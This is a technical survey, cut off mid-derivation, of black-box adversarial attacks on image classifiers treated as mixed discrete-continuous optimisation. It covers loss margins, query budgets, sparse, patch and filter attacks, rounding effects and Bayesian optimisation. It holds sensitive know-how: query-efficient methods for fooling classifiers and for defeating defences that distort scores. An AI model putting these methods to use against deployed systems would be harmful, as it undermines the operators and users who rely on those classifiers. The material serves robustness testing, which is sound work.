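# Black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers as mixed discrete-continuous optimisation

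## What does a black-box attacker know, and what is being optimised?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The change to an image can be so faint that a person still sees a horse while the classifier, the program that assigns the image to a class, returns "cat". In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to produce such inputs by optimisation, using full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and instead sends images to the classifier, reads the answers, and searches for a small change that causes an error.

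Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, say these attacks are widely used to test how robust a classifier is, and expect that developers will have to show compliance with robustness standards under rules such as the EU AI Act. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails near one particular image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust there, because a better search might have succeeded. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. The tests probe a worst case rather than what criminals usually do. NIST cites an analysis of a commercial phishing detector whose real attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

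### Images, scores and a four-pixel example

A computer stores a colour image as an array with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) represents a CIFAR-10 image with 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet image with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. It rescales the raw values, which run from 0 to 255, to lie between 0 and 1.

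An image is a point $x$ in $[0,1]^d$, where $d is the number of pixel values. The target classifier (the one under attack) is a function $f$ that maps $x$ to $K$ scores, one per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. The scores may be logits, which are raw outputs of any size, or probabilities that sum to 1. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities without changing their order.

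Take a grey image of four pixels, $x = (0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9)$, and an invented classifier with three classes:

$$f_{cat} = 2x_2 + x_4, \qquad f_{dog} = x_1 + 3x_3, \qquad f_{fox} = 2x_1 + x_4.$$

The scores are 2.1 for cat, 1.7 for dog and 1.3 for fox, so the label is cat, which we assume is correct. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. Raising the first and third pixels by 0.1 and lowering the other two by 0.1 gives $(0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8)$. The cat score falls to 1.8 and the dog score rises to 2.1, so the label becomes dog. The added vector, $\delta = (0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$, is the perturbation, and $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example. With a limit of 0.05 the attack is impossible, because moving every pixel by the full 0.05 in the same directions, which are the most damaging ones, still leaves cat ahead of dog by 1.95 to 1.90.

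### How large a change counts as small

Papers in this literature commonly measure the size of a perturbation in three ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. L0 counts what changed, which for the sparse attacks in later sections means the number of altered pixels. Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the measure, as the toy classifier shows.

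| Change to the image | Cat | Dog | Fox | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every pixel by 0.05 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Every pixel by 0.10 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Third pixel only, by 0.14 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 1.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |

The single-pixel change is smaller under L2 and L0 but larger under L-infinity. The choice of norm also alters the search. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can set each value independently. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) observed that successful perturbations usually push nearly every value to the limit. Under an L2 limit, more change in one place leaves less for another. An L0 limit forces the attacker to choose which pixels to change.

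The size of the limit, usually written $\epsilon$, matters at least as much. Square Attack repeatedly recolours randomly placed squares and keeps whatever helps. Against ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, it needed 73 queries on average and never failed with $\epsilon = 0.05$ in L-infinity. With $\epsilon = 4/255$, about 0.016, it needed 652 and failed on 0.3% of images. Only the smaller limit kept the changes imperceptible; Andriushchenko and colleagues describe perturbations at 0.05 as visible. Zarzecki and Arabas found a harder floor on CIFAR-10, where a limit of 0.01 effectively blocked every general-purpose optimiser they tried. (They also subtract a penalty for L2 size from the quantity they maximise, which discourages large changes without forbidding them.)

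### What the attacker can see

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge but can often query the system, sending one image and receiving one answer per query. The attack is score-based if the answer includes class scores and decision-based if it contains only the predicted label.

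Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce the specific wrong label the attacker chose beforehand.

An attacker who sees less of the classifier's output can need many more queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) reports targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier under three kinds of access. The median attack took 11,550 queries with probabilities for all classes, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million with only the top label. Methods have improved a lot since, and NIST now puts the typical figure for recent techniques below 1,000 queries, though it doesn't separate targeted from untargeted attacks.

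Some classifiers return scores for only a few leading classes, which gives an attacker more information than a bare label but less than full scores. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found only one designed for this case, although many commercial interfaces work this way. They adapted Square Attack to use only the top score, but a published label-only attack mostly outperformed it, so the extra information helps only if the attack can exploit it.

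The scores may also be deliberately misleading, because some defences alter the returned scores but leave the top label unchanged. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) showed that an attacker could get around one such defence by switching between lowering and raising the observed loss whenever progress stalled. This reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

One reason for a tester who owns the classifier to use a black-box attack is that a defence can make the gradient useless as a guide without removing the classifier's errors. White-box attacks normally follow the gradient, which gives how fast the loss changes as each number in the image changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues re-examined a defence whose classifiers, according to a gradient-based test, still labelled 88.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 76.1% of ImageNet images correctly under attack. Square Attack, which uses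 no gradient, reduced those figures to 15.8% and 0.4%.

### The attack loss

A score-based attacker needs one number that tells how close an attempt came. The usual choice is the margin between the true class $y$ and its strongest rival:

$$L(x+\delta) = f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x+\delta).$$

The attacker looks for the $\delta$ that minimises $L$, while keeping $\delta$ within the size limit and every value of $x + \delta$ between 0 and 1 so that it is still a valid image. The untargeted attack succeeds once $L$ is negative, because some other class then scores higher than the true class. In the four-pixel example, the margin $L$ starts at 0.40, falls to 0.05 when every pixel moves by 0.05, and reaches −0.30 when every pixel moves by 0.10.

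Sign conventions vary. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) maximises the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the true class, so an attack succeeds when the value is above zero. This is equivalent to minimising the logit margin, because each log-probability equals the class's logit minus the same normalising term, which cancels in the subtraction.

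A simpler loss would only push down the true class's score. Tariolle and Yger (2026) compared the two losses in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. On ResNet-50, with 15,000 queries allowed, Square Attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with the margin loss and 85.0% of the time with the simpler one. They attribute the difference to drift, in which the probability taken from the true class spreads over many rivals and the search moves among them without bringing any one to the top. The median attack took about as long with either loss, which suggests that the margin loss helps mainly on hard images.

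For a targeted attack with target class $t$, the corresponding margin is

$$L_t(x+\delta) = \max_{k \neq t} f_k(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),$$

and again a negative value means success. The maximum runs over all classes other than $t$, because the label goes to whichever class scores highest overall, and beating the true class is not enough. Suppose the attacker of the toy classifier wants fox and may make larger changes. Lowering the second pixel to 0.3 and raising the first to 0.4 gives cat 1.5, fox 1.7 and dog 1.9. Fox has passed cat, yet the label is dog, and $L_t$ is still +0.2. Only when the attacker also lowers the third pixel to 0.4, which takes dog down to 1.6, does fox win, with $L_t = -0.1$.

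With 1,000 classes, the changing maximum in the targeted margin can slow the search. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this margin inefficient in practice and suspected that the highest-scoring rival class kept changing, so that successive changes to the image tended to cancel out. They switched to the cross-entropy of the target class, $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is its probability. This loss depends on every class's score. With it, Square Attack reached randomly chosen targets on every ImageNet image they tried, in 4,584 queries on average. Unlike the margin, the cross-entropy does not cross zero when the attack succeeds. A target with probability above one half must be the predicted class, but it can also be predicted with a much lower probability if the rest is spread over many other classes, so the attacker has to check the label as well.

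The attacker's choice of target class strongly affects the success rate. Tariolle and Yger steered two attacks on ResNet-50 towards a random wrong class while still counting any misclassification as a success. The success rate fell from 81% to 53% for Square Attack with the cross-entropy loss, and from 43% to 14% for SimBA, which tries small steps along one fixed direction at a time.

### No gradient, and few queries

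Computing the gradient of the loss takes the classifier's internal weights, which a black-box attacker does not have. The attacker can estimate it by nudging the image and watching the loss. Nudging each number in turn would cost over 150,000 queries for one gradient of one ImageNet image. A cheaper estimate, given by Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, uses $m$ random directions $u_i$ and a small step $\mu$:

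$$\widehat{\nabla} L(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L(x+\mu u_i) - L(x)}{\mu}\, u_i.$$

Each estimate takes $m + 1$ queries and is noisy when $m$ is small, and the attacker needs a new one after every step. In the decision-based setting, the formula almost always gives zero because a small change to the image rarely changes the label. Ilyas and colleagues instead added random noise to the image many times and averaged how highly the target class ranked. This recovers a graded signal but multiplies the number of queries, which helps explain the 2.7 million.

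Queries are scarce for several reasons. A provider may charge for them, and Ilyas and colleagues quoted one commercial price in 2018 at which a million queries cost 2,400 dollars. Providers also limit the rate of requests, and Suya and colleagues add that a long run of near-identical images may arouse suspicion. Queries take computing time even when a tester runs them on private hardware. *STROKE* (2026), a paper on sparse attacks, says that query efficiency is often the primary bottleneck in black-box work.

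Because queries are scarce, experimenters set a query budget, the maximum number allowed per attack. An attack fails if it finds no adversarial example within the budget. Budgets vary widely. Shukla and colleagues noted in 2019 that papers typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries per image, and set out to use fewer than 200. *Think Global and Act Local* (2021), which treats an attack as an optimisation over discrete and continuous variables, allowed 250 queries for each of its 450 targeted attacks.

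The success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed within the budget. Experimenters normally attack only images that the classifier already labels correctly, since the others need no attack. If a classifier gets 92 of 100 images right and the attacker fools it on 69 of those, the success rate is 75%. A larger budget can only raise the rate, so the figure means little without the budget and the perturbation limit. If a paper gives its budget in "iterations", that number may differ from the number of queries.

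### Two things called a surrogate

An attacker can make fewer queries to the target classifier by using a substitute that is easier to evaluate. Papers use the word "surrogate" for two quite different kinds of substitute.

In optimisation, a surrogate is a statistical model of the quantity being optimised. Suwandi and Yin (2026) use the word this way in *GRAPE*, as do Shukla and colleagues. The model takes a candidate perturbation and returns a predicted attack loss, often with a measure of uncertainty. The attacker fits it to the results of the queries made so far, perhaps a few hundred numbers for one image, and uses it to choose the next query.

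Elsewhere in the attack literature, a surrogate is a second image classifier. Chistyakova and Pautov train one to imitate the target, and Suya and colleagues use the word for any classifier the attacker holds locally. Like the target, it takes an image and returns class scores. The attacker can inspect it and compute its gradients, and an adversarial example built against it sometimes fools the target too.

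A single method can use both a statistical model of the attack loss and a second classifier. In *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) fit a statistical model whose prior comes from a second classifier, and they explain in a footnote that "surrogate model" means the classifier. Shukla and colleagues had used that term for the statistical model and called the second classifier a "substitute". This report follows their usage. A *surrogate model* is always a model of the attack loss that is quick to evaluate, and a *substitute classifier* is always another image classifier that the attacker can inspect.

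## Which parts of an attack are discrete and which are continuous?

Before attackers can fit a surrogate model or run any other search, they must choose the numbers that describe an attack. One description of an attack on an ImageNet image lists 150,528 changes, one per colour value. Another gives the position of a small patch and the texture inside it. The description determines which choices are discrete and which are continuous, and there is often more than one reasonable way to divide them.

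### The general problem

Call the discrete choices $h$ (which pixels, which position, which operation) and the continuous ones $v$ (how much to change them). A fixed rule $T$ turns the original image $x$ and these choices into a new image. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H},\; v \in \mathcal{V}(h)} F(h, v), \qquad F(h, v) = L\big(T(x; h, v)\big),$$

where $L$ is the attack loss. (Optimisation papers usually write the objective as $f(h, x)$, but $f$ and $x$ already stand for the classifier and the image here.) Each query gives the value of $F$ at one pair $(h, v)$, and the query budget caps the number of pairs. The attack succeeds at the first negative value, so there is no need to find the true minimum.

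The set $\mathcal{V}(h)$ contains the continuous values allowed for a given $h$, subject to any perturbation limit. If $F$ were a sum $a(h) + b(v)$, the attacker could find the best $h$ and the best $v$ separately. $F$ usually isn't such a sum, because the best amount of change depends on where or how the attacker makes it. This interaction is the main reason mixed problems are hard.

Discrete variables can be ordered or categorical. A patch's column number is ordered, so column 11 lies between columns 10 and 12 and probably has a similar effect. The choice of photo filter is categorical, because filter 2 in a list isn't halfway between filters 1 and 3.

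### Masks and coordinates

A sparse attack may change only $k$ pixels, so the attacker must decide where to make changes and how large to make them. Earlier methods often picked the positions by hand or by a rule of thumb and then optimised the sizes. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, put both decisions into one problem. They write the perturbation as a product, $\delta = m \odot p$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones, and $p$ holds the magnitudes. For an image of $n$ pixels the sparse attack becomes

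$$\min_{m,\,p} L(x + m \odot p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m \in \{0,1\}^n, \quad \sum_i m_i \le k,$$

with every value of the new image between 0 and 1. This is a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the general notation, $h$ is the mask and $v$ the magnitudes.

Suppose an attacker of the four-pixel classifier can change one pixel ($k = 1$) by at most 0.2. There are four useful masks, and each leaves a problem in one continuous variable. The lowest margins the attacker can reach are 0.20 with the first pixel, 0.00 with the second (a tie, which isn't a success), −0.20 with the third and 0.20 with the fourth. Only changing the third pixel can succeed, and only if its value rises by more than 0.133. The attacker can try all four masks here, but there are about 21 trillion masks for changing three pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

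If $m_i = 0$, the magnitude $p_i$ has no effect, so the attacker learns nothing from a query about the best magnitude for any pixel that the mask leaves out. White-box attackers have the same problem. *Sparse-PGD* (2024), which uses the same factorisation, notes that the gradient for the magnitudes is zero at every unselected pixel.

Fan and colleagues had the classifier's gradients, and they turned the mixed problem into an equivalent continuous one. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021), which alters a network's stored weights rather than images, describes a solver for such problems and cites their work as a user of it. The solver replaces the condition that each $m_i$ is 0 or 1 by two continuous conditions:

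$$0 \le m_i \le 1 \;\text{ for all } i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n \left(m_i - \tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac{n}{4}.$$

Under the first condition, each squared term is at most 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only when its entry is 0 or 1. The sum can therefore equal $n/4$ only if every entry is 0 or 1. The continuous problem is equivalent to the discrete one, but it is no easier in principle because the second condition confines the search to the surface of a sphere.

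Other white-box methods relax the mask instead. *SAIF* (2022) allows any mask value between 0 and 1, limits the sum of these values to $k$, and limits each magnitude. *AutoAdversary* (2022) keeps the mask values close to 0 or 1 and adds a penalty on the mask's size to the loss. Sparse-PGD updates a continuous version of the mask and converts it to zeros and ones before building each perturbation. All of these methods need gradients, so a black-box attacker can use the formulation but not the algorithms.

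A shorter code exists for attacks on very few pixels. Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, describe each changed pixel by five numbers: two coordinates and a red, a green and a blue value. Sixteen pixels take 80 numbers, and the limit on the number of pixels holds automatically. If the pixels must form a block, a row or a diagonal, the code needs only one pair of coordinates plus the colours, which makes 50 numbers for sixteen pixels. (Freely placed pixels still did best on five of the six models they attacked.)

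The short code can list the same sixteen pixels in any order, so the search space contains many copies of each attack. Botocan and colleagues search it with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by adding the scaled difference between two candidates to the best one. This treats pixel coordinates like any other numbers, which makes sense only if neighbouring pixels have similar effects.

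### Patches, shapes and filters

A patch attack replaces a small region of the image, usually without limiting how much the pixels inside it change. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, write the result as

$$x_{adv} = (1 - A) \odot x + A \odot \tilde{x},$$

where $A$ is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\tilde{x}$ supplies the texture. The patch has a fixed size of 25 × 30 pixels, so the whole mask follows from the coordinates of one corner. The position is discrete and the texture continuous.

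They tested how strongly a patch's position and texture interact on 1,000 face images. When they fixed the position and optimised the texture, the texture tended to resemble the nearby facial feature, such as an eye of a different shape. They then fixed a texture and tried every permitted position. The successful positions clustered around the original one, and the score for the target identity fell as the patch moved away. Trying an existing texture in a new position therefore doesn't reliably show how well that position could work with a texture optimised for it.

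Searching 2,250 colour values and a position together would take many queries. Wei and colleagues instead compute the texture from the gradients of other face-recognition models, which serve as substitute classifiers, and search only over the position and the settings of that computation. The settings are a continuous weight for each substitute and a step size chosen from 20 values from 0.01 to 0.20. A small neural network outputs a probability for each position and step size, and the centre of the bell curve from which each weight is drawn. The attacker draws a few candidates, queries them, and adjusts the network so that good draws become more likely. Since each position has its own probability, the attacker can rule out positions that would cover the eyes or mouth by setting their probabilities to zero.

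This simultaneous search succeeded 65.6% of the time on average, across targeted and untargeted attacks on three models. A method that alternated between position and texture averaged 55.1%, one that changed only the texture 46.8%, and one that changed only the position 39.0%. Wei and colleagues take the 10.5-point gap between the simultaneous and alternating methods as evidence for optimising both at once. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their method got its textures from substitute classifiers, while the alternating one had to estimate gradients by querying the target. That difference also explains most of the gap in queries. For untargeted attacks on one of the models, the simultaneous method used 11 queries and the alternating one 1,105. The alternating and texture-only methods both estimated gradients through queries, so the 8.3-point gap between them is a better estimate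 of how much changing the position raises the success rate.

An attack can also use many patches. *Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) covers the image with translucent circles, triangles or rectangles. Seven numbers between 0 and 1 describe a circle: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. The program multiplies the centre's coordinates by the image's height and width and rounds to the nearest pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a coordinate may have to change by about 0.03 before the circle moves. The order in which the shapes overlap is also discrete, and the search occasionally reshuffles part of the list of shapes to explore other orders.

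In an attack that applies image filters, the choice of filter is a categorical variable. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni, 2021) applies a sequence of filters modelled on five from Instagram. Each has an intensity, whose effect depends on the filter, and a strength $s$ that blends the filtered image with the original in proportions $s$ and $1 - s$. An outer search chooses the sequence, stored as a list of integers, and an inner search chooses the intensities and strengths. When the outer search swaps one filter for another, it gives the new filter random settings, because the old settings would have a different effect.

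Baia and colleagues looked for a single sequence of filters that would fool a small CIFAR-10 network on as many images as possible. They fitted it on 200 images and tested it on 9,800 others. The success rate on the new images was 63.7% and 63.8% with two kinds of evolutionary search for the filter settings, and 56.3% with a simpler method that kept the better of the inherited settings and randomly changed ones. Searching the continuous part more carefully therefore helped somewhat. Their best sequences used all five filters, and no filter could appear twice, so the only discrete choice left was the order of the filters, which has 120 possibilities.

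### When the continuous part can go

Under an L-infinity limit there is a good argument for ignoring magnitudes altogether. If the limit $\epsilon$ is small, the loss is roughly linear near the original image:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope with respect to value $i$. Each $\delta_i$ can vary independently between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, so the sum is smallest when every value moves the full distance against its slope. The magnitudes are then all known and only the signs remain. In the four-pixel example the slopes of the margin between cat and dog are −1, 2, −3 and 1. The best signs are plus, minus, plus, minus, and the margin is $0.40 - 7\epsilon$.

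The argument depends on the norm, because under an L2 limit the best step for a linear loss is proportional to the slopes, so their magnitudes matter. It also depends on the loss being nearly linear over the whole permitted range, which is much less plausible for a patch that can take any colour or for a strong filter.

Real perturbations tend to sit at the extremes. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack that repeatedly follows the gradient and pulls the image back inside the limit. Most of the changes were at $\pm\epsilon$. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, counted 70.43% at the extremes in 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a widely used collection of mainly white-box attacks. These counts partly reflect the algorithms,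 because an attack that changes every value in equal steps and stops at the limit will leave many values there even if it doesn't need to. The other 30% or so were smaller changes, so magnitude may still matter on some images.

Moon and colleagues fix the size of every change at $\epsilon$, so the attack becomes a search for the best set $S$ of values to raise, with all the others lowered. Trying every set would take $2^{3072}$ queries for a CIFAR-10 image, so their Parsimonious attack changes whole blocks of pixels together. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it starts with an 8 × 8 grid of blocks in each of the three colour channels, which makes 192 plus-or-minus choices. It adds a block to $S$ or removes one when doing so improves the loss, and later splits each block into four. Most attacks succeed before the blocks get very small.

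Measuring every block's gain again after each change would use up the query budget. The algorithm therefore ranks the blocks by their last measured gain and re-measures only the top one. If its new gain still exceeds the others' old ones, the algorithm adds it to the set. This would always select the best block if gains could only shrink as the set grew, a property called submodularity, but attack losses are not submodular in general. Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel example in which the gain from raising one pixel grows from 0.57 to 1.43 once the other has been raised. They argue that real losses are close enough to submodular for the method to work.

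The Parsimonious attack succeeded more often and with fewer queries than Bandits and NES, which both estimate gradients. Against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a budget of 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 98.5% of images and took 722 queries on average. Bandits, which reuses earlier gradient estimates, succeeded on 94.9% with an average of 1,030 queries, and NES, the attack of Ilyas and colleagues, succeeded on 80.3% with 1,660. In targeted attacks with a budget of 100,000 queries, Parsimonious succeeded on 99.9% of images with an average of 7,485 queries, and NES on 99.7% with 16,284. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, Parsimonious succeeded 48.0% of the time, slightly more often than 20 steps of white-box PGD (47.2%).

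These comparisons change the search algorithm along with the search space, so they can't show how much the restriction to $\pm\epsilon$ helped. A cleaner test comes from Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*. They divide the image into square tiles and change all the pixels in a tile by the same amount. In the continuous version the amount is $\epsilon \tanh(\tau_i)$, which lets $\tau_i$ take any value while the change stays within the limit. In the discrete version it is $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and the search adjusts the probability of each sign:

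$$P(+\epsilon) = \frac{e^{a_i}}{e^{a_i} + e^{b_i}}.$$

Both versions can use the same optimiser, an evolution strategy called DiagonalCMA, which samples candidates from a bell curve, then shifts and reshapes the curve towards the better ones. The results below are for Inception v3 with the tile setting fixed at 50.

| Attack | Continuous: success | Mean / median queries | Only ±ε: success | Mean / median queries |
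|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 98.7% | 623 / 191 | 97.4% | 485 / 38 |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.03 | 96.5% | 971 / 429 | 94.1% | 799 / 293 |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 79.2% | 1,958 / 1,175 | 71.3% | 1,188 / 849 |
| Targeted, ε = 0.05 | 94.0% | 6,768 / 3,797 | 64.2% | 8,957 / 4,619 |

The discrete version has the lower median query count in every untargeted row, and at $\epsilon = 0.05$ it needs only a fifth as many queries. Part of this advantage comes from luck on easy images, since random tiles of $\pm\epsilon$ often fool a classifier at the first attempt. The discrete version also fails more often in every row, and the difference in failure rate is largest where the task is hardest. These failures partly explain its lower means, which cover only successful runs and so leave out the hard images where it failed.

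The failures are more likely to come from the conversion to probabilities, which doubles the number of variables and makes each query a random draw, than from the restricted search space, which is the explanation Meunier and colleagues give. They also ran the Parsimonious attack, which is just as restricted to $\pm\epsilon$, and it succeeded on 100% of the same kind of targeted attack and on 80.3% of the untargeted ones at $\epsilon = 0.01$. Enough successful perturbations evidently exist at the extremes. The Parsimonious attack can also refine its blocks, which isn't possible with fixed tiles, and this may explain part of the difference. Under these limits, dropping the magnitudes seems to do little harm, provided that the search suits a discrete problem.

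### The rounding problem

An ordinary image file is strictly discrete, because its raw values are integers from 0 to 255. With a limit of 8/255, each value has 17 possible changes, from −8 to 8, including no change. Wang and colleagues use this count to compare search spaces. A CIFAR-10 image has $17^{3072}$ possible perturbations, or about $10^{3780}$, but only roughly $10^{925}$ if every value must change by the full 8 in either direction.

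Even with numbers that large, treating the values as continuous and rounding at the end can ruin the attack. In the four-pixel example, raising the third pixel from 0.50 to 0.64 changed the classification from cat to dog, with a margin of −0.02. If the file format stores only tenths, the pixel becomes 0.6, the dog score drops to 2.0, and the classification returns to cat, which scores 2.1.

Real image formats are much finer, and rounding moves a value by at most half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, or look for the smallest perturbation that changes it. They finish close to the decision boundary, where thousands of tiny rounding shifts can together push the image back across. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 published attack and verification tools with their default settings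 and checked the results before and after conversion to integers. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. The table shows a selection of these tools, each tested on 100 ImageNet images.

| Tool | Access | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W (L2) | White-box | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | White-box | 100% | 23% |
| BIM | White-box | 100% | 100% |
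| Bandits | Score-based | 94% | 11% |
| DBA | Decision-based | 100% | 28% |
| NES-PGD | Score-based | 100% | 53% |
| GenAttack | Score-based | 100% | 91% |

The rows don't rank the tools, which attacked different classifiers with different goals and limits, so only the drop within each row matters. C&W and DeepFool, which both seek small perturbations, have large drops. BIM has none because it changes pixel values in whole levels.

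An attack that uses only $\pm\epsilon$ avoids the problem if $\epsilon$ is a whole number of levels. FGSM, a one-step white-box attack, had a default limit of 0.3, or 76.5 levels, on a set of handwritten digits, and a few of its examples failed after rounding. When Bu and colleagues changed the limit to 76/255, none did. The popular limit of 0.05 has the same defect because it equals 12.75 levels. Of the 14 affected tools, FGSM was the only one that they could repair completely by changing its settings. Three others improved but became slower or made more visible changes, and ten didn't improve.

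The attacker can also round before every query, so that the measured loss always belongs to a valid image. The loss then changes only in jumps, so the attacker learns little from very small steps. Moon and colleagues tried a noise size of 0.001, about a quarter of a level, when they tuned NES for comparison. If the attacker started from a stored image and rounded after adding that noise, only about one value in twenty would change. Bu and colleagues searched over the integers directly, and their black-box method still succeeded in close to 100% of both targeted and untargeted attacks.

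### Five ways to treat the discrete part

A small invented problem shows what each way of handling a mixed problem gives up. An attacker can put a grey patch in one of three places, A, B or C, and choose its brightness $v$ between 0 and 1. The attack loss, unknown to the attacker, is

$$F(A, v) = 0.05 + (v - 0.2)^2, \quad F(B, v) = 0.30 + (v - 0.5)^2, \quad F(C, v) = 5(v - 0.6)^2 - 0.02.$$

Only a patch at C with a brightness between about 0.54 and 0.66 succeeds.

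In **relax and round**, the attacker allows partly transparent patches in several places at once, searches with a continuous method, and rounds to a single patch at the end. Suppose that half-transparent patches at A and C with brightness 0.4 give a loss of −0.05, which is a success but not a permitted attack. Keeping only A gives 0.09 and keeping only C gives 0.18, so both fail, and an attacker who picks the lower loss keeps A, which is the wrong place. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes the same problem with sparse attacks that first solve a relaxed problem. After conversion to a sparse perturbation, the image will probably no longer fool the classifier, because the conversion loses information.

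**One-hot encoding** replaces the choice of place with three variables, with A as (1, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0) and C as (0, 0, 1). It represents each place exactly and doesn't impose an order on them. But a continuous method can propose points in between, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the attacker reads the largest entry as the choice, that point means A, and so does (0.9, 0.1, 0), which leaves large regions where the loss doesn't change. The encoding also increases the number of variables from two to four. For one pixel in a 224 × 224 image, it needs 50,176 variables where two coordinates would do, and it puts every pair of pixels at the same distance, so the search loses the information about which pixels are neighbours.

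An attacker can discretise every continuous variable. With brightness limited to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, there are 15 candidates, and the attacker can query them all. The best is C at 0.5, with a loss of 0.03, and the attack fails because the successful range falls between two grid points. Steps of 0.1 would include 0.6 and raise the number of candidates to 33. That is manageable for one continuous variable, but ten of them at 11 levels each have about 26 billion combinations. The Parsimonious attack avoids this growth only because two levels per variable are usually enough and its search doesn't visit every combination.

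The attacker can **alternate**, finding the best place for the current brightness, then the best brightness for that place, and repeating. Starting from a brightness of 0.2, the losses are 0.05 at A, 0.39 at B and 0.78 at C. The attacker picks A, finds that 0.2 is already its best brightness, and is stuck. Starting from 0.5, C has the lowest loss, 0.03, and adjusting the brightness there makes the attack succeed. The starting point matters because a brightness tuned for one place makes the others look bad, much as Wei and colleagues found with textures. A nested search like that of Baia and colleagues partly avoids this by tuning the continuous settings for each new discrete choice before judging it, which takes more queries per choice.

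A **native search** keeps the place as a label and the brightness as a number, and uses moves suited to each. In the simplest version, the attacker treats each place as a separate problem. All three curves are parabolas, so three queries per place determine each one exactly, and a tenth query confirms that the attack succeeds at C with brightness 0.6. This method loses no solutions, but nothing the attacker learns at A helps at C. Using it for one grey patch with 50,176 possible positions would take more than 150,000 queries, so an attacker searching natively over many options needs some way to judge which of them are alike.

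## How does Bayesian optimisation choose the next query when variables are mixed?

Bayesian optimisation uses past queries to predict which untried attacks are likely to work. The usual surrogate model, a Gaussian process, predicts the loss of each candidate attack and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It bases these predictions on past results and a kernel, a function that scores how similar the losses of two attacks are likely to be. In a mixed problem, the kernel has to compare attacks that differ in both categorical and continuous variables, and the attacker has to search over both kinds of variable to find the next query.

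### The loop

After a few random queries, the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to all past queries and their losses.
2. Find the candidate with the highest acquisition function, a score that combines predicted loss and uncertainty.
3. Send that candidate to the target classifier, and stop if the attack succeeds.
4. Add the result to the data.

Only step 3 uses up the query budget. The other steps take the attacker's own computing time.

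Write $z = (h, v)$ for a candidate's discrete and continuous choices together. Let $\mathbf{y}$ hold the past losses, rescaled to average zero, $K$ the kernel values for every pair of past queries, and $\mathbf{k}(z)$ the kernel values between the candidate and each past query. The predicted loss and its variance are

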